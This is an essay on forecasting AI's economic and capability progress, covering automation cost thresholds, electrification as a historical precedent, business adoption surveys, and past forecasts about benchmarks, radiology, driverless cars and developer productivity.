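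Others expect the weak links to stop limiting growth sooner. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects earlier automation than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to disagreement over bottlenecks.

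A business can also redesign its product so that it no longer needs the slow step. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) describes how cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks inside the branch, while mobile banking removed most reasons to visit a branch. A value of σ measured from existing ways of working can miss this kind of change.

Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. An AI that surpasses people only at software could add little to national income and still help someone attack the financial system.

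### When a price crosses a threshold

An employer will hand a task to AI when doing so costs less than having a person do it. The price of running the model is only part of that cost. If running it costs *a*, checking costs *v*, and an error that does damage *D* slips through with probability *e*, AI is cheaper when

$$a + v + eD < w$$

where *w* is the cost of a person, including the person's own mistakes. Suppose a person handles an insurance claim for $10. The AI costs $2 to run and $5 to check, and 5% of claims contain an unnoticed error that costs $100. The total is $12, so the insurer keeps the person. Even a free model would only match the person's $10. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the total drops to $9 and the insurer has a reason to switch.

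AI use spreads more suddenly through an industry when employers have similar costs. If every insurer pays between $9 and $10 to process a claim, a fall in AI's total cost per claim from $10 to $9 leads all of them to switch. If insurers' costs are spread evenly between $1 and $21, the same fall leads only one in twenty to switch. An entire industry can therefore change within a year or two of a modest improvement, while the economy changes gradually because AI becomes the cheaper option at different times in different industries.

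Jones and Tonetti point out that switching from a person to a machine saves nothing at the moment when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting cheaper faster than people get more productive. If the AI's total cost falls by 30% a year, an employer who switched at that moment saves 30% after one year and 83% after five. The number of firms using AI can therefore rise well before productivity does.

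Changing an organization also costs money up front. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that firms will invest more readily when AI can do a whole job. Suppose ten jobs together cost $800,000 a year and reorganizing the department costs $500,000. The reorganization takes at least two years to pay for itself if AI can do 30% of each job, but less than eight months if AI can do the jobs entirely.

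Electric power had a price threshold too, and small users reached it first. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites an 1891 lecture that compared electric power with steam. Small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel, so a workshop that needed little power usually saved money with an electric motor, while a large mill with an efficient steam engine did not. Printers and publishers, who also valued clean and steady power, owned over a quarter of the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing in 1889.

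### Forty years of electric motors

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared computers with electric power (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Twenty years after Edison's 1879 light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Neither share reached half until about the 1920s.

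Devine describes how factories ran before electric motors. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

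Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For years most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which wasted less power, but the machines still had to be arranged around the shafts. The full benefit came when engineers gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

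David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why unit drive mattered so much. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-story building. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, so work moved faster and workers did less carrying. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

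The table combines the shares of factory power with productivity figures that Devine reproduces, both set to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electricity's share of factory power grew from under 5% to half, and output per hour rose by 28%. Over the next ten years its share grew by less, but output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital fell throughout the first period, partly because owners were adding motors to equipment they already had, and then recovered. A forecaster in 1919 who judged electricity by its effect so far would have missed most of its value, even though it already supplied half of factory power.

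David blamed the delay mainly on old factories that still worked and weren't worth tearing down. Architects and engineers also needed practice in designing the new kind. Power became much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917, as regional utilities built large central stations. Conditions in the 1920s then favored investment in new buildings.

Electricity was only one cause of the boom. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to other prices were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had strong reasons to keep experienced workers and use their time better. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation, although they find that gains in output per unit of capital were largest in the industries that electrified most.

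Newer evidence suggests that factories did not need decades to learn how to use electricity. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues compared American industries and counties from 1890 to 1940, using distance to early hydroelectric plants to isolate electricity's effect. Productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived, and factories soon reorganized. If this is right, much of the national delay came from waiting for cheap power rather than from slow adjustment within each factory. That wait may be shorter for AI, because a software company can offer a new model to customers everywhere on the day of its release.

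### Diffusion and ability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this kind of history to argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it, and that its full economic impact will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply a small impact.

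The argument separates stages that people often treat as one, and Narayanan gives examples of each in slides for a talk about the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the products on simple projects, and eventually people change how they work to suit the technology. Benchmarks measure progress only in the first stage, so a model's score does not show whether a product based on it is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts.

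*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Scott Alexander had already made an overlapping argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Unlike the readers' motives, two other objections bear on whether the essay is right.

A tool's abilities can change how quickly it is adopted. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, but a capable agent can read a company's old documents, write the software that connects it to existing systems, and use the same screens and email accounts as an employee. If agents take over enough of this work, better models will shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Agents cannot do all of it, because a company still has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a regulator may have to approve. David also noted that computers are in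 one way harder to absorb than motors, because old factories eventually wear out and force their owners to rebuild, whereas a company's data and procedures can last indefinitely.

The other objection is that AI companies can speed up their own research with a new model before releasing it, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled supports this objection, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks. The results of faster research still have to pass through the later stages before they affect a hospital or a building site.

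The claim about thresholds is strongest for the whole economy, where thousands of industries have different costs and rules, and weaker for any single industry. Under both the models of linked tasks and the arithmetic of prices, a smooth improvement in AI can cause a sudden change in use, so a forecaster of a single industry needs to know how close it is to such a change.

### Business use in late 2026

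The longest official record of business AI use in the United States comes from a Census Bureau survey of 200,000 businesses, sent every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces its results. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10% did. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18% because the question had changed. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) shows that it moved between 17% and 20% from December to early May. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it had reached a quarter by December 2026 and was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

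Short dips in this record have misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large companies using AI less. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart with data up to October 2026. Use had risen steadily since February in firms of every size, and had reached 40.7% among those with at least 250 employees. Firms' plans have been a better guide over short periods. About 9% said at the start of 2025 that they expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use had matched that figure by the end of June.

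Estimates of AI use vary because surveys count different things. The Census figure counts a two-person shop the same as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study by Census researchers, found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment. Workers may also use AI on their own. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

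Most of this use is shallow. In the Census study, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. Someone who works twice as fast for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week produces less than 4% more.

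The measured effects are small as well. Nine in ten of those executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Profit is an imperfect measure of AI's contribution, because when every competitor has the same tool, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices.

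The Census Bureau has asked firms twice whether AI changed their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said employment had increased and 2.6% said it had decreased. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, although many more firms were using AI. In every sector except information, at least 92% of firms reported no change. Firms gave these answers before the models of late 2026, which can finish tasks that take a person a week.

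More recent counts are harder to interpret. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 layoffs that employers or others blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. They may also shrink by not replacing people who leave, and layoff counts don't include those lost jobs. The construction jobs depend on continued building, so they reflect investment in AI more than its use.

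The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. By the bottleneck formula, a firm would gain 1.4% in productivity if AI made 33 minutes of work in each 40-hour week instant and left the rest unchanged.

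## How forecasts drawn from early systems have fared

It is too early to tell whether executives who expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years are right, but many older forecasts can now be checked. Each combined what AI systems could do at the time with an assumption about what would stay the same, and errors usually came from that assumption.

### Tests that models passed years early

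In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for June 30 of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) compares the first year's predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, the best score was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. The forecasters had given a probability to every possible score, and they had considered results that high very unlikely on both tests.

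Forecasters had seen GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail at the MATH benchmark and assumed that similar models would improve gradually. Google then trained a language model, Minerva, further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. Much of the gain therefore came from changes in how the model was trained and used.

Google published the result on the day the question closed. Had it closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The error is easier to judge in years, since the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, three years after it came. They also made one error in the other direction, slightly overestimating how quickly image classifiers would learn to withstand deliberately altered pictures.

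Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell near the middle of his predictions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Before forecasting MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more text.

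The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
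| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

When the participants answered, the best models solved about half of the problems in MATH, most of which are much easier than Olympiad problems. Three years later, in July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level on Olympiad problems. Superforecasters normally do well by assuming that the world changes slowly, but here that assumption made them less accurate than the experts.

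#### From 6% to 98% in fourteen months

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3%, from OpenAI's o4-mini. Most leading models solved none of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% in November. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that it had solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

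A forecaster in November 2025 could have extended the early scores in two ways. A straight line through 6.3% in July and 19% in November reaches about 50% in September 2026. The other method extends the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), which can keep growing by a constant factor without the score exceeding 100%. The odds had risen 3.5-fold in four months, from 3:45 to 9:39. At that rate they reach about 5:1 by September, a score of 84%. Both forecasts are too low, but the second would have given the forecaster reason to think models might solve nearly the whole test within a year.

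The conditions of the test also changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI allowed models ten times as many tokens from November 2025. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 of those problems were unsolvable as first written, o4-mini's three correct answers would have been out of at least 29 sound problems, or about 10%.

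Experts were still forecasting too little progress at the end of 2025. In a survey that closed on December 20, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the article says the set contained only 15 problems, which means the model had solved five and a single lucky answer would have raised its score by almost seven points.

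#### The Riemann hypothesis

The same institute asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In late 2025, experts and superforecasters both put the chance of this happening by 2030 at about 20%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, put it at 40%. The biggest influence on his estimate was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide how much to trust Hassabis, who had inside knowledge but also a product to promote.

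In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had predicted 2035, and in July they had predicted the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many of those forecasters had not updated their numbers for some time, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. They had also had a warning on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*).

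Mayland had given a solution by 2027 only a 2% chance, and he will almost certainly be right. The Clay Institute accepts a solution no sooner than two years after publication, so it cannot recognize this one before late 2028. A forecast about a prize can therefore be right even if the forecaster did not expect anything like the proof.

Some forecasters may now have overcorrected. Within a week of the announcement, the price on a betting market implied a more than 50% chance, up from 5%, that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

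### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He had watched neural networks overtake older image recognition methods within a few years, and he assumed that a machine that read scans better than radiologists would replace them.

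Ten years have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had grown by 55% by 2025, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His remark combined a forecast about software's ability to read scans with one about employment. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so the employment forecast could fail even where software read scans well.

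Forecasts about driverless cars failed partly because the ability itself came late. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Test cars could already drive many ordinary streets, and people in the industry assumed they would soon handle the rest. But a car has to handle rare events as well as common ones, and an error can kill. The institute estimates that driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

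Waymo, Google's sister company, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's analysis of over 270 million miles found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. A forecaster who called driverless cars a failure in 2021 would also have been wrong, though more accurate than Zimmer about that year.

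The median expert on the institute's panel expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland doubled the 2024 share of 0.27% every year, which gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Waymo's service has grown a little more than threefold in the two years since late 2024, when it gave roughly 150,000 rides a week. Yearly doubling would have meant fourfold growth, so Mayland's lower forecast looks closer so far.

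### An economic forecast built on early tools

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard result in economics, which holds for small improvements:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

About 4.6% of tasks, weighted by economic value, would be affected within ten years, with an average saving of 14.4% on those tasks. Multiplying the two gives an overall saving of 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year. The 4.6% and 14.4% figures were also calculated by multiplying other numbers.

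| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could speed up | 19.9% | Ratings of what GPT-4-era models and software built on them could do |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision |
| Labor cost saved on each | 27% | Two experiments with early tools |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | Economic statistics |

The first two rows multiply to 4.6% and the last two to 14.4%. The 27% is the average of two results. In one experiment, professionals who used the first version of ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in 40% less time. In the other, customer-support workers with an assistant based on GPT-3 resolved 14% more problems an hour.

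Three of the four inputs depend on the models that researchers had studied. A more capable and cheaper model can help with more tasks, make more of them worth automating, and save more on each. Doubling all three inputs raises the gain eightfold, to 5.3%. Acemoglu treated them as fixed for ten years, in effect assuming that AI would do about as much for a worker in 2034 as in 2023.

He thought even 0.66% was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expected smaller savings on work that depends on context, and allowing for this reduced his estimate to 0.53%. However, the formula leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could add a great deal.

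Nobody can score the forecast until 2034. The small effects that firms reported up to early 2026 are compatible with it. The executives expect a gain of 1.4% in three years, about twice what the forecast predicts for ten, although they were asked about a slightly different measure of productivity.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

A randomized trial soon supported Acemoglu's doubts about harder tasks. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For each task, a virtual coin toss determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

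| Who estimated | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, before the results | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, before the results | −38% |
| The programmers, before starting | −24% |
| The programmers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The experts knew that models did well on programming benchmarks and that earlier experiments had found large gains. In one, programmers finished a very simple web server 56% faster with AI. The experts assumed that such gains would carry over to experienced people working on familiar projects. But these projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards that a model could not learn from a short instruction. Even the programmers, who had just done the work, misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

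Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same kind of work. That August, METR started a new experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

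By then AI had become useful enough to make the experiment unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

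Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI saves 60% of the time on a third of them and none on the rest. The true average saving is 20%, but if programmers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the experiment measures only 12%. METR therefore thinks its raw figures are probably a lower bound. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speedup at about 6% in the raw data and 20% under assumptions chosen to favor large gains.

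In July 2025, the first trial was good evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mature projects but weak evidence about anything later. Experts had overestimated how much AI would help these programmers at the time, but anyone who treated the slowdown as permanent would have underestimated how much it helped a few months later.

### A break in Anthropic's trend

Extending a trend is hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Extending the trend also worked recently for Epoch AI's capability index. The best score rose from 136 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A straight line through those two points gives 166 to 167 for September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,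 but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, so forecasts that extended the earlier trend would have been much too low. Such a break is hard to recognize when only one or two models have departed from the trend.

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the trend.

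Anthropic estimated how much progress had sped up by fitting one line before a chosen model and a steeper one after it. The estimate depended on which model Anthropic chose.

| Assumption | Points a year | Added in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 13.6 | 8 |
| Break at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 17 |
| Break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 39 |

The steepest line depends almost entirely on the scores of two models released two months apart, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A two-point error in either score would change the slope by about 12 points a year.

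Opus 4.7 was weak evidence that Mythos Preview was an exception. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, but a company's best result doesn't fall when it releases a weaker model. Leaked material had described Mythos as a new class of model, larger than Opus, so their scores may belong to different series. Anthropic had also had little time to use Mythos Preview to improve Opus 4.7.

By October, METR estimated that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Placing the break in the trend at Opus 4.5 implied about the same acceleration, while placing it at Opus 4.6 implied a 4.3-fold acceleration. METR compared somewhat different periods, so the close match with the Opus 4.5 figure is partly luck. Still, forecasters would have predicted too little progress if they had dismissed Mythos Preview as an exception, and far too much if they had extended the steepest line.

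### Whether errors lean one way

Many of these cases suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do but expect it to change society sooner than it does. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a fairer test because it uses a survey that asked the same people about both. It compares predictions from 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, with the situation at the end of 2025.

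| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

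The forecasts of ability were too low on two of these tests, too high on one and almost exact on the other. People who expect rapid progress and know the recent scores can evidently avoid most of the usual underestimate. Part of that underestimate comes from the choice of tests, because researchers build new benchmarks from problems that current models fail. A score that starts at 5% can rise much further than it can fall.

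On social effects, the forecasters overestimated public concern threefold and underestimated revenue by almost half. The revenue figure in the survey was several months old, but that explains only part of the error. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it, as the more optimistic respondents expected, gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

Revenue can grow as fast as customers sign up, but replacing radiologists or taxi drivers requires hospitals, regulators and cities to change how they work. Most of the predictions that were too high concerned changes of that kind. The 2022 tournament suggests that this error is not specific to AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least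 thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

The usual examples are a biased sample because people remember the forecasts that failed badly. Suppose forecasters make 200 predictions, each with a range that has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Even if they judged every probability correctly, about 20 results will fall outside the range, and a list of those 20 would make them look incompetent. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey, taken six years before ChatGPT became famous, in which 352 AI researchers predicted the dates of 32 milestones. It concludes that their expectations were "just right" overall, rather than too high or too low.

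Scoring every question in a set chosen beforehand avoids this bias, but the results on different questions can still share a cause. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models caused all four of the superforecasters' misses on AI. If the four results had been independent, and the superforecasters' probabilities correct, all four would have occurred together about once in 32,000 tries. Because they shared a cause, the chance of all four was much higher than that, and they count for little more than one large mistake about the pace of progress.

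## How to forecast effects that depend on scale

The superforecasters of 2022 assumed that language models would keep improving at roughly the same pace. Every forecaster has to assume that something will stay constant. Methods differ in what they hold constant, and some of these assumptions remain more accurate than others as AI scales up.

| What the forecaster projects | What has to stay the same |
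|---|---|
| The behavior of present systems | The model, or at least its weaknesses |
| Training inputs, converted into ability | How much ability a given input buys |
| An index or time horizon | The slope, and the link between the score and useful work |
| The history of past technologies | How fast people and organizations adapt |
| The nature of a much stronger system | Whatever the argument takes to be true of any capable system |

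Projecting present behavior works for a hospital choosing software this month, because it will use the same model it tests. The method does badly over longer periods, as METR's early-2025 trial with programmers showed.

### From inputs to ability

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such AI existed yet, so there were no scores to extend. Cotra instead used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the first thirty years of a life take about 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the evolution of the brain would take about 10⁴¹. Cotra also made several estimates between these extremes for training a network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra then projected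 chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford each of these "biological anchors". The median was around 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later.

This method can produce a date even when every present system fails at the task. But the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depends heavily on the weight given to each. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 900 times the lifetime anchor and a hundred-trillionth of the evolutionary one.

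The assumed rate of algorithmic progress also mattered. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given ability to halve every two to three years, which implies a four- to eightfold reduction between 2020 and 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. At eight months, the reduction over the same period is 512-fold. That figure doesn't apply to training runs of every size, since the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, but it shows how much one wrong rate can shift a forecast.

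Later models drop the comparison with brains and let AI itself add to the inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a higher capability index gives a company more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort raises the index again. A forecaster can look for evidence on each link separately. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled convinced Davidson that higher capability adds much more research labor than he had thought. The finding also counts against the most pessimistic views of how much labor adds to total effort, because extra labor had sped up progress without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson still thinks that shortage could come later, particularly if the best new algorithms show their value only in larger runs.

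Each link can also weaken the effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only one input to progress.

Inputs are most useful for predicting when a trend must end. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and raises that share tenfold a year, the share reaches 100% after two years. From then on, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. Someone who looked only at the models' scores from those two years would see rapid progress and no reason for it to slow.

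### Extending a score

Forecasters can extend a capability index without a theory of what causes progress, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Its weakness is that slopes change, as the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index did in April 2024. Epoch AI also dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October of that year.

Epoch AI chooses between a straight line and steeper curves by fitting each one to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. This exposes curves that match the past only because they are flexible. It can't reveal a break in the trend that hasn't happened yet, but a forecaster can assign one a probability. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, and at the start of each year there is a 25% chance that the rate doubles, which can happen only once. A straight line predicts a gain of 28 points over two years, which is still the most likely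 result, but there is a 44% chance of a gain of 42 or more.

How a model's score relates to the work it can do is a separate problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index. Even a perfect forecast of the index would therefore not tell us the year in which an employer could hand a job over to AI.

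Past technologies help more with that last stage, because they show how long organizations take to change. They provide little evidence about what the new technology itself will be able to do. The estimate of how long change will take also depends on which precedent the forecaster picks. Factories took decades to switch to electric motors, while bank customers adopted mobile banking much faster.

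### Steinhardt's case against pure extrapolation

Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the 2021 benchmark forecasts, argued in 2022 that extending trends undermines itself as a way to predict AI. In his terms, engineers extend measured trends, while philosophers reason about what a very capable system would be like, often with thought experiments. Most machine-learning researchers favor the engineers' approach, and Steinhardt is sympathetic to it.

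His argument starts from four occasions when more of something made a new kind of result possible:

- Around 1995, cheap storage made it practical for machines to learn from data. Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.
- Around 2015, faster chips and larger data sets let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods that do better at small scale.
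- In 2020, GPT-3 learned tasks from a few examples in its input.
- In 2021, researchers discovered grokking, a delayed jump in a small network's accuracy.

The gaps between these dates are 20 years, 5 years and 1 year. If this pattern continues, we should expect trends to break more and more often.

Taken literally, this is weak evidence, because it rests on only four events. Steinhardt acknowledged that his list probably favored recent events, though he expected the point to hold anyway and offered to bet on it. The events also differ greatly in importance, from the rise of machine learning, which changed the whole field, to grokking in a tiny network, which is a laboratory finding. If the list had included findings from the 1990s and 2000s that were no more important than grokking, the long early gap might have disappeared.

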